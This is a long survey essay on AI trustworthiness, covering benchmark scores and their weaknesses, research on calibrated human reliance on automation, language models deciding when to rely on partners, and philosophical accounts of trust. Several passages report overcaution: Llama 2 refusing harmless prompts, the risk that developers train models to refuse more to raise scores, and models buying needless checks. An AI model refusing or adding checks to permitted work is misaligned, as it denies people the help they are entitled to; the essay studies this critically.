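| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.55 | 54.12 | Robustness |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 47.33 | 1.96 | Machine ethics |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher average than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its lowest score is almost 10 points below Flash's. Someone who saw only Llama's average of 47.33 would not know that it scored 82.91 for privacy and 79.20 for safety, but 12.60 for fairness and almost nothing for ethics.

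The lowest score is also an imperfect summary, because some tests are harder than others. All eight image generators did worst on truthfulness, with scores from 28 to 45, so ranking them by their lowest score would rank them by truthfulness alone. It would be better to set a minimum score for each property based on how the model will be used, as NIST's advice about context implies. For example, a model that reads medical records needs a higher privacy score than one that writes birthday poems.

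A plain average weights every property equally, but the properties on which models' scores differ most affect the ranking most. Among the language models, scores for advanced AI risk ranged from 55.70 to 90.59, while scores for fairness ranged only from 72.90 to 81.65. If Huang and colleagues had left out advanced AI risk, GLM-4-Plus would have risen from 12th place to 1st, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 14th to 3rd. Whether to include that category is debatable, and the choice largely determines which model ranks as the most trustworthy.

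The scores also probably contain an error. For 16 of the 19 language models, the published figures for fairness and privacy are identical to two decimal places, most likely because someone copied one column into the other. The averages include the repeated figures, and less than 0.7 points separate the top five models, so even a small correction could reorder them. For example, if Gemini 1.5 Pro's true privacy score were 5 points lower, it would fall from second place to fifth.

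### From a score to trustworthiness

The inference from a high score to a trustworthy model depends on four premises:

1. The tested properties are the ones that make a model trustworthy.
2. Each test measures the property it is named after.
3. The overall score combines the properties sensibly.
4. The model will behave in use as it did in the tests.

The third premise is doubtful for the reasons above. The others raise questions of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Psychologists have faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests. They usually check whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept, whether it can be told apart from measures of different concepts, and what happens when people start to use it.

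Both suites omit transparency and accountability, along with benevolence and integrity, two of the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. The gap is wider for AI agents, which take actions for a user instead of only producing text. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) imagines a grandmother who has to use an agent to renew her passport. She needs to know that her application reached the passport office and nobody else, and that the agent used only the information it needed. If the office rejects her by mistake, she needs a way to challenge the decision and get it corrected. If the software fails, a person should be able to take over.

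Alglave turns these needs into ten "pillars" of trust, including accountability, contestability, redress and limits on what the agent may delegate. This is a proposal without a test suite, and Alglave expects that there may be more or fewer pillars. But the example shows how little the grandmother would learn from a model's scores, because most of what she needs depends on the software around the model or on the passport office. Alglave acknowledges that engineers cannot supply all of it, since redress needs support from the law.

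If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Six models appear in both TrustGen's ranking for language alone and its ranking for images with text. Among these six, Gemini 1.5 Pro comes first on language and fifth on images with text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fifth on language and first on images with text. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.4. Much of this is due to advanced AI risk, which only the language tests include. Without it, the correlation is about +0.5, although six models are too few to establish much. A model may also really be more trustworthy with text than with images, in which case there is no single answer to how trustworthy it is, as the earlier point about trusting a system to do a particular task suggests.

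There is clearer evidence of disagreement from measures of trust itself. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, measured how much one copy of a language model trusted another, in three ways:

- They asked it 18 questions from a psychological scale for people in close relationships, such as whether the other behaved consistently.
- They offered it investment games, in which it could hand over part of a budget of up to $100,000 and hope to get some of the proceeds back.
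- They checked how often an argument from the other copy changed its answer to a contentious question.

They repeated this after about two dozen attempts to build trust, such as a short friendly conversation. Results were similar across the parts of the questionnaire, across the games and across the persuasion tests, but the correlations between these three types of measure were either low or strongly negative. After the attempts to build trust, for example, DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed, but it invested less when the stakes were high, which indicates less trust, and became much easier to persuade, which indicates more.

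Some of the disagreement may come from the method. Buyl and colleagues measured changes from a starting point, so a model that already gave the most trusting answer could only move toward less trust. A change of answer could also reflect suggestibility rather than trust, and it is doubtful that a language model has an attitude of trust at all. The study concerns trust rather than trustworthiness, so it doesn't directly count against TrustGen, but it does show that two tests with "trust" in their names don't necessarily measure the same thing.

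**Separation from general ability.** Sun and colleagues deliberately defined trustworthiness separately from utility, by which they mean how well a model performs its tasks. Yet TrustLLM's website reports that models' trustworthiness rankings are often close to their rankings on ordinary leaderboards. TrustGen's language results fit this pattern. They include six pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, and the larger model has the higher average in five of them. (With images and text, it does so in only two pairs out of four.)

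Some overlap is reasonable, because competence is part of trustworthiness. A model that doesn't understand a question can't answer it truthfully. But several tests named for other qualities seem to measure understanding. Sun and colleagues note that classifying moral behaviour or recognising a stereotype requires a capable model. A fraudster who knows that fraud is wrong would get full marks for judging whether actions are right or wrong. As models become more capable, their ethics scores are likely to rise even if developers do nothing to make them behave better.

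A company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in trustworthiness. Researchers could guard against this by comparing models of similar ability, much as Yang and colleagues compared calibration between models after controlling for accuracy. A model that leaks less personal data than others of equal ability has improved in a way that a general leaderboard wouldn't show.

When customers choose models by a score, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can. If refusals earn points, one easy way is to train the model to refuse more often. Llama 2's refusals of harmless prompts show what could result, although the model came out before TrustLLM, so its developers can't have been aiming at that score. Papademas and colleagues worry about "ethicswashing", in which a company makes a show of ethical standards without acting on them. A company could use a high average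 score for this, particularly if it didn't mention the low scores included in it.

Published scores can also be useful. A company finds it harder to ignore a privacy leak once outsiders have measured it, and the outsiders can repeat the test on the next version. These benefits come mostly from the separate scores, which developers can also use to see what to fix.

The fourth premise is that models behave in use as they do in tests. Whether they do is partly a question of honesty, which belongs with alignment evaluations. A simpler difficulty is that a high score doesn't mean a model is trustworthy in every context, as Huang and colleagues warn. For example, no general benchmark includes a particular hospital's patients, staff and procedures.

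### Whether to call it trustworthiness

Sun and colleagues could reply that they defined "trustworthy" and then measured most of what the definition covers. Scientists often give ordinary words a technical meaning. In physics, for example, a person who stands still holding a heavy box does no work on it, and people accept this as a technical use of the word. A technical definition also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two researchers who disagree about whether Llama 2 refuses too many harmless requests can count the refusals, but it's much less clear how they could settle a disagreement about whether it has goodwill.

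I find this defence persuasive for the definition, but less so for the choice of word.

The technical meaning of "work" in physics does little harm, because nobody decides to rely on something after hearing a physicist say it did work. But calling something trustworthy means recommending that people rely on it. A hospital manager who sees a "trustworthiness score" of 82 is likely to take it as a recommendation, and may never read the definition.

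Papers also tend to bring back the older meaning. Huang and colleagues open their paper with a line from the self-help author Stephen Covey, "Trust is the glue of life", which is about relationships between people. A few pages later, they report trustworthiness scores for image generators. Alglave compares this kind of drift to advertising, which uses "love" to sell ovens. Alglave doesn't object to measurement, and hopes that some of the ten pillars will prove measurable, but worries that the word "trustworthy" will become trivial.

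Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue that we should call software reliable rather than trustworthy, because it has no will or motives and can't betray anyone. They would keep "trust" for the people who design and deploy it. For the wider field they prefer "responsible AI", because "trustworthiness" suggests a measurable property of the technology. But "responsible" has much the same problem, since software can't take responsibility either. "Reliable" is the better replacement, although it doesn't obviously include privacy or fairness.

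A new word might not end the dispute. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that people disagree about "trustworthy AI" because they have different views of the world, and it describes four of these views. People who treat trust as a matter of measurement (the technocratic view) might ask how accurate the melanoma model is. Those who treat it as a social contract (the relational view) might ask what the hospital owes its patients. The critical view, which contrasts trust with power, might lead people to ask who gains when the maker calls the model trustworthy. The pragmatic view, which is concerned with everyday checking, might lead them to ask how a patient could check a result.

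A discussion at one university can't show how common these views are. But the argument would explain why adding tests doesn't satisfy the critics of benchmarks. Someone who wants to know who gains from the label won't find out from a seventh or eighth score. The scores are still useful, because the hospital needs to know how accurate the model is.

A paper can legitimately give "trustworthiness" a technical meaning as long as it makes clear what the word means wherever it is used. One way to check is to replace the word with its definition. Huang and colleagues report that the image generator CogView-3-Plus achieved the highest trustworthiness score, ahead of DALL-E 3. By their definition, this means it had the highest average across tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. DALL-E 3 scored much higher on truthfulness (44.80 to 32.13) and safety (94 to 71), while CogView-3-Plus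 scored higher on fairness and privacy. When the definition is written out, readers can decide which of these qualities matter for their purpose.

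## Competence and well-calibrated reliance

A benchmark average covers thousands of outputs, but a user has to decide whether to rely on a particular one. Engineers and psychologists were studying that decision in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before language models existed. They wanted operators' trust to match what a machine could do, so they saw more trust as an improvement only when people trusted the machine too little.

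### Muir's operators

In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how people come to trust computerised decision aids, to help match that trust to the aids' abilities. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) places this model near the start of research on "calibrated" trust. (Trust calibration compares a person's trust with a system's abilities, so it differs from a model's confidence calibration.) Muir expected trust in machines to develop in stages, as trust between people often does. People would first care whether the machine was predictable, then whether it was dependable, and finally they would have faith in it.

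Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model in two experiments with a simulated pasteurising plant, where operators could leave the automation in control or step in themselves. Operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust significantly, even a fault with no effect on the plant's overall performance. The operators may have overreacted, but their response could also be sensible, because a harmless fault may be a sign that a harmful one will follow.

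The stages appeared in the opposite order, with faith mattering early and predictability later. In their influential review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before seeing it work, so at first they had little else to go on. But the results may not be robust. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as failed because the patterns in the data did not match.

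Many other studies in Lee and See's review support the broader finding that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Lee and See describe how either tendency can reinforce itself. People watch a trusted machine less closely, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Someone who doesn't trust a machine may never switch it on, and so never find out that it works. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one leaving everything to the machine and the other doing everything by hand.

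### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) introduced names that researchers still use for errors in how people rely on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how it will affect the people who still have to do part of it.

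Lee and See give examples of the first two. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

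Disuse is sometimes the designer's fault rather than the operator's. Parasuraman and Riley observe that false alarms often cause it, because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a plant develops a fault in 1 hour out of every 1,000, and its alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and 5% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm will sound 99 times when there is a fault and 4,995 times when there isn't, so only about 2% of alarms are real. An operator who ignores an alarm will usually be right, but if she ignores them all, she will miss the 99 faults it detected. The remedy is to improve the alarm rather than persuade her to trust it, since responding to every alarm would mostly waste her time.

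### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in a machine into three kinds:

- Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence, using the three grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. The match between purpose and benevolence is the loosest. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies those of its designers.

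The melanoma model's accuracy of 95% is information about performance. If a doctor also learns that the model responds to the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles, she has information about process, and a reason to think the model may be less accurate in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. If she learns that the developers built the model for adults, she has a reason not to use it on a child, however accurate it has been.

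Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable. A doctor who knows only a model's past accuracy may stop trusting it after it misses one melanoma. If she also knows that the model is less accurate on blurred photographs, and that this photograph was blurred, she can keep trusting it on sharp ones.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a machine's abilities. Calibration is the match between the level of a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse. (They call the shortfall "distrust", though other researchers use that word for a separate attitude.)

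Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of ability. It is poor if a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Trust can be right on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose a doctor and a model each judge 500 moles, and the model works from photographs:

| | Sharp photographs (250) | Blurred photographs (250) | All 500 |
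|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 96% | 72% | 84% |
| Doctor's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The doctor examines her patients in person, so blurred photographs don't affect her. If she expects the model to be right 84% of the time on every mole, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it has no resolution. If she knows only the model's average accuracy and her own, she knows that the model is usually better than she is but can't tell when, so her best policy is to accept every label, which gives 420 correct answers. If she knew that the model does worse on blurred photographs, she could accept its labels on the sharp ones and rely on her own judgement for the rest. She would then get 240 of the sharp ones and 200 of the blurred ones right, or 440 in all.

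Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or time. A doctor whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the model to measure a mole but not to label it. If her trust had high temporal specificity, it would change soon after an update changed the model.

Trust often lags behind a machine's actual reliability. Lee and See describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, then a smaller effect that faded over time. Trust also took time to recover after a fault. An equation based on this pattern accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. So even an attentive operator may trust a machine too much just after it breaks and too little just after a repair.

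General willingness to trust differs from any of these. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. One result doesn't prove that trusting people are better monitors, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as evidence of carelessness.

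### Measuring whether people rely at the right times

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that come close to capturing resolution in behaviour. Researchers ask a person for her own answer, show her the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out, the measures are:

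relative AI reliance = cases in which she switched to the right answer ÷ cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which she kept her right answer ÷ cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 100% on both.

The doctor in the example above disagrees with the model about 100 of the 500 moles. In 60 of these cases she is wrong and the model is right, and in the other 40 she is right and the model is wrong. Here is how four policies would work out:

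| What she does when they disagree | Labels accepted | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every label | 0 | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| Accepts every label | 100 | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| Accepts half at random | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Accepts labels on sharp photographs only | 50 | 75% | 87.5% | 80 |

If she accepts all 100 of the model's labels, she is right 60 times. If she accepts labels only on sharp photographs, she accepts 45 of the 60 right labels and 5 of the 40 wrong ones. She labels the other 50 photographs herself and gets 35 right, which brings her total to 80. She is right 20 more times while accepting half as many labels.

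The acceptance rate can't distinguish the last two policies at all, although one gives 30 more correct answers than the other.

Researchers need both measures, because a change that improves one may worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made them more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

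### What counts as appropriate

Researchers agree that people should accept good advice and reject bad advice, but they disagree about how to measure whether people do. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured whether the AI's influence made the person's decisions better or worse.

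The choice can greatly change the result. In the mole example, the doctor and the model make the same mistake about 40 moles. On the traditional view, these all count as overreliance, because the model was wrong and her final answer matched it. The model gave 80 wrong labels in total, so she would appear to over-rely on half of them even if she never looked at its output. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by leaving out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. However, their measures then miss any harm done by agreement itself, such as when a doctor doesn't ask for a second opinion because the model confirmed hers.

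The three views even have conflicting names for the same behavior. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third view.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that it's unreasonable to call every acceptance of a wrong answer a mistake in reliance, because people don't know which advice is right when they have to decide. The doctor who accepts labels only on sharp photographs accepts 5 wrong labels and rejects 15 right ones. The usual definition counts all 20 decisions as inappropriate. But if the sharpness of the photograph is the only clue she has, each of those decisions was the best she could make, and no policy would have given her more than 80 correct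 answers on average.

They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when the two disagree, and then separate two kinds of loss:

- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

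In the example, the ideal decision-maker follows the model in 50 of the 100 disputed cases and gets 80 right. A doctor who accepts every label gets 60 right, and the 20 answers she loses are all due to her reliance level. A doctor who accepts half of the labels at random gets 50 right. Her reliance level matches the ideal, so the 30 answers she loses are all due to poor discrimination. The first doctor would benefit from being told that her own judgement is better on many moles, while the second needs to learn which moles those are.

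The framework can also explain an apparent contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet under the usual definition, most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that this happens because the usual definition mixes the amount of reliance with the ability to discriminate.

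This approach is harder for researchers, who have to decide what information a person had and how much she could have learned from it. If the doctor could also have felt the texture of the mole, the ideal decision-maker might do better than 80. But the approach measures losses by their consequences, so a researcher can count a missed melanoma as far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas the two simple percentages treat these errors alike.

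All these methods require a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, where there may not be one. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, nobody can calculate her relative AI reliance. Researchers could still ask whether she understood the advice, or whether its reasons reflected her values, but neither is a test of accuracy.

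### When trust is right by luck

Trust can also match a machine's abilities by coincidence. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such cases from trust with a proper basis. It uses the word "contract" for anything that a user might expect a model to do, such as label moles correctly or treat patients of every race equally well. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes that the model can fulfill it and accepts vulnerability to what the model does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can fulfill it.

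Defining trustworthiness relative to a contract makes it harder to use "trustworthy" vaguely, because the speaker has to name the contract. A model can be trustworthy for accuracy on sharp photographs but untrustworthy for privacy. Each of the European Commission's requirements could serve as a contract. But the definition covers only what a model is capable of, not whether it will keep a contract that it could keep.

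On this account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can usually afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. A doctor who trusts a model because its interface looks professional will therefore often be right. But if the company made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, her trust would stay the same, which shows that the quality of the predictions did not cause it.

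The doctor who accepts labels only on sharp photographs could be in this position. Suppose she has never seen the test results and accepts those labels because sharp photographs look more professional. She gets 80 of the 100 disputed moles right, as does a colleague who follows the same policy because she has studied the results. The two doctors would have identical scores on every measure in the table. If an update then made the model worse on sharp photographs than on blurred ones, the colleague would see the new results and change her policy, but the first doctor would keep accepting the same labels and harm some of her patients.

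By this definition, trust based on forged performance reports isn't warranted, because the model's real abilities did not produce the reports. Trust based on the maker's logo isn't warranted either, even if the model happens to be good.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring their trust again. The amount their trust changes indicates how far it was warranted. This is a clear improvement on a single questionnaire, but it has practical difficulties. Trust takes time to adjust, so a second measurement made too soon will make warranted trust look unwarranted. A drastic change to the model would also make almost anyone's trust look partly warranted, since even a doctor who trusts the model because of its logo would notice if it started labelling every mole "melanoma".

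They also hold that, because trust requires risk, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Vereschak and colleagues similarly found that experiments did not fully incorporate the vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude that definitions of trust include, and warned that some may therefore have measured something other than trust.

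In another of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a model for yes-or-no credit decisions is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about the rest, a loan officer can trust it for the first group, even though its average accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

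### People relying on language models

Most of these measures come from experiments with systems that predict a single label. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this let researchers treat reliance as accepting or rejecting all or part of an output. Reliance on a chatbot is harder to treat this way. A doctor who asks one about a rash may get a plausible diagnosis, a wrong dose and a useful reference in the same answer, and may use the reference while ignoring the rest.

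Recent experiments add to the evidence that what people say about AI is only a rough guide to how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, accounting for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying less on the system, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more. The correlations can't show whether checking the evidence made people more cautious or cautious people checked more.

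People can rely more on a source they say they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students and had them compare answers from people and from AI to electrical engineering questions. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's mathematics but used it anyway, because it was always available ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one said) and nobody would judge them.

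This result is only suggestive, because the study had eight students and no record of their actual study habits. But it shows why Pal, Duddu and colleagues doubt that better-calibrated trust would reduce overuse, since these students already knew that the AI made mistakes. Their behaviour may also be appropriate. One student said they could check the AI's answers in private, and a person who checks an unreliable source may learn more from it than from an expert they never consult.

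Improvements in overall scores can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations increased agreement by similar amounts whether the advice was right or wrong. In Guo, Wu and colleagues' terms, the explanations seem to have changed people's reliance level without improving their discrimination.

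### Language models relying on others

Language models increasingly have to decide when to rely on other agents, because developers use them to delegate work, take advice and check results. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on this in 324 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help with it or take it over. The instructions give the costs and the rules that govern the partners' performance, so Chu and Huang could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost at each decision, including its effects on later ones.

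The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three stages. It also shows how far each model's decisions fell short of the best available action on average, on a scale from 0 for the best action to 100 for the worst. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best opening move gave a worse immediate result but revealed something useful about the model's partners.

| Model | All three choices best | Average excess cost | Best opening move when learning paid off |
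|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96 | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68 | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19 | 3 of 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect, so current methods can produce a model that handles these problems well. The ranking of the other models depends partly on the measure. Gemini made the best choice at every stage more often than DeepSeek did, but its mistakes were worse.

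Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that were alike except for the evidence about a partner or the process that produced it. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their decision in exactly the pairs where they should have, but they didn't always choose the right action. In one case, the cheapest policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a contract with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the incentives after a success and a full guarantee after a failure. In Lee and See's terms, these models had good resolution but poor calibration, because they responded to the evidence in the right direction but started out too cautious.

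Excessive checking was common. In 32 scenarios, the best opening move was to test neither partner, but Gemini bought a test in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. All the models together bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have reduced later costs. In another scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Someone who judged a model's caution by how often it checked would have rated these decisions highly.

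The models that bought too many tests could also miss information that was available without buying one. In one scenario, a model could reserve routes from two advisers or rely on one. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but would show only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was any good, and reduced the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought the useful information when it came from a separate audit, but never chose to get it by dividing the work differently.

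Chu and Huang's study measures decisions rather than attitudes, despite the word "trust" in its title, and defines calibrated reliance as keeping expected costs low. It ran each main scenario only once per model. A more important limitation is that it gave the models the odds and costs from the start. A real agent would have to estimate how often its partner fails and how much a failure would cost, which may well be the hardest part.

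Knowing exactly how reliable a partner was did not always lead to the right decision. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang repeated decisions after giving the models the exact probability of each state their partners could be in. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight and made five new ones. The same probability can call for different actions depending on how serious a mistake would be, how hard it would be to check and whether the result could change the decision. A doctor might reasonably get a second opinion on a "benign" label that is 98% likely to be right, but accept without checking a model's guess about which folder to file the photograph in, even if that guess is only 70% likely to be right.

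## Goodwill, commitment and whether they apply to AI

A language model that delegates a job to a partner at the lowest expected cost relies on that partner well. Most philosophers would not call this trust, because they think trust requires something more than reliance. They disagree about what else it requires, and the answer determines whether anyone can trust an AI system at all.

### Betrayal and disappointment

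Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, separates trust from reliance using the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his punctual daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were relying only on habits that had nothing to do with them.

According to Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Mere reliance can rest on almost anything else about a person, including fear, greed and routine. Suppose someone poisons food in the only local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits. If they also count on the shopkeeper not to want his customers harmed, they trust him as well as rely on him.

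Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's "possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The trustor usually gives the other person something to care for, with some freedom to decide how. Parents cannot list everything a babysitter should do, but they expect him to recognise the limits of the job. If he paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his motives.

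This freedom lets a surgeon who acts carelessly, or against a patient's interests, pass the result off as an honest decision that turned out badly. The patient may go on trusting the surgeon, who can then do more harm. Baier describes this as vulnerability to "disguised ill will".

Betrayal is a good test for trust but not a perfect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the family car, half expecting him to misuse it, in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible. If he misuses it, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. People also have feelings that don't fit the situation, such as rage at a car that won't start. So the test has to be whether it would be reasonable to feel betrayed, and each of the main accounts of trust is an attempt to explain when it would be.

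### The confidence trickster

On Baier's account, if someone helped us out of goodwill and then stopped caring, we have lost more than her help. But a confidence trickster also relies on goodwill. He may choose a victim because she is kind and count on her kindness to get her money, yet he has no grounds to feel betrayed if she refuses. Richard Holton used this case to argue that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust.

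Karen Jones tried to repair the account in 1996. In her version, the trustor is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, and also expects that person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on them. This explains why trust can be unwelcome. People may object when an acquaintance starts counting on them, even though few mind being thought kind.

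*Trust and the Trickster Problem* (Cogley, 2012) uses the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff to show that the repair doesn't solve the trickster problem. Suppose Madoff tells a potential investor that he has raised most of the money for a wonderful deal, and that he and the other investors will lose the opportunity unless she contributes the rest. He expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, as Jones's extra condition requires. Yet if she says no, we expect him to shrug and look for another victim.

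Cogley's solution is that people who trust someone believe that person owes them goodwill, at least in some part of their dealings, as friends, partners, and parents and children owe it to each other. Madoff knows that his victim owes him no such goodwill. The solution works, but it makes trust depend partly on what the trustee owes, not only on how she feels.

It also leaves unsolved the older problem of what "goodwill" means. If it means friendly feeling, we seem to trust many people without expecting it, such as strangers we ask for directions. If it also includes conscientiousness and a sense of duty, then nearly any decent motive counts as goodwill. Jones came to think the broad version was a "meaningless catchall" and gave up the account.

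Her later view is that a trustworthy person is competent and responds to the fact that someone is counting on her. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* defends this view and compares rivers, dogs and people. A farmer can control a river with embankments, but the river can't anticipate what he will do. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do, since it reacts to signs that the other is about to attack or play. A person can also recognise that somebody has planned around what she will do, and treat that as a reason to do it. On this view, we need separate words for trust and trustworthiness because people have this extra ability.

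The drawback is that a trustee can respond only if she knows that someone is counting on her. Baier thought much trust goes unnoticed. A traveller who falls asleep on a train trusts the strangers around her not to take advantage of her, though they may never think about her.

### Responsibility, interest and commitment

On Holton's own account, which avoids guessing at motives, to trust someone is to rely on her while treating her as a person responsible for what she does. This includes being ready to feel betrayed. The trickster isn't ready to feel betrayed, so he doesn't trust his victim.

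One objection is that readiness to feel betrayed doesn't show when the feeling would be justified. A friend who misses an appointment because her train broke down has not betrayed anyone. In another objection, Katherine Hawley describes a woman who cooks dinner every night and a partner who comes to rely on it. He treats her as a responsible person in every way, but he knows that she doesn't want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If she doesn't cook one evening, he has no reason to feel betrayed.

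Hawley thought the dinner lacks a commitment. According to Metapsychology's review of *How To Be Trustworthy*, she held that we trust people to do something when we believe they are committed to doing it and we rely on them to keep that commitment. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats what is left. The colleague relies on her for lunch but doesn't trust her to provide it. If the two start planning their lunches together, the colleague may reasonably expect an apology on a day when there is no food.

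Kant's neighbours would also have trusted him if he had promised to pass their houses at a fixed time. They could then have complained when he slept in, although his habits would have been no more regular than before.

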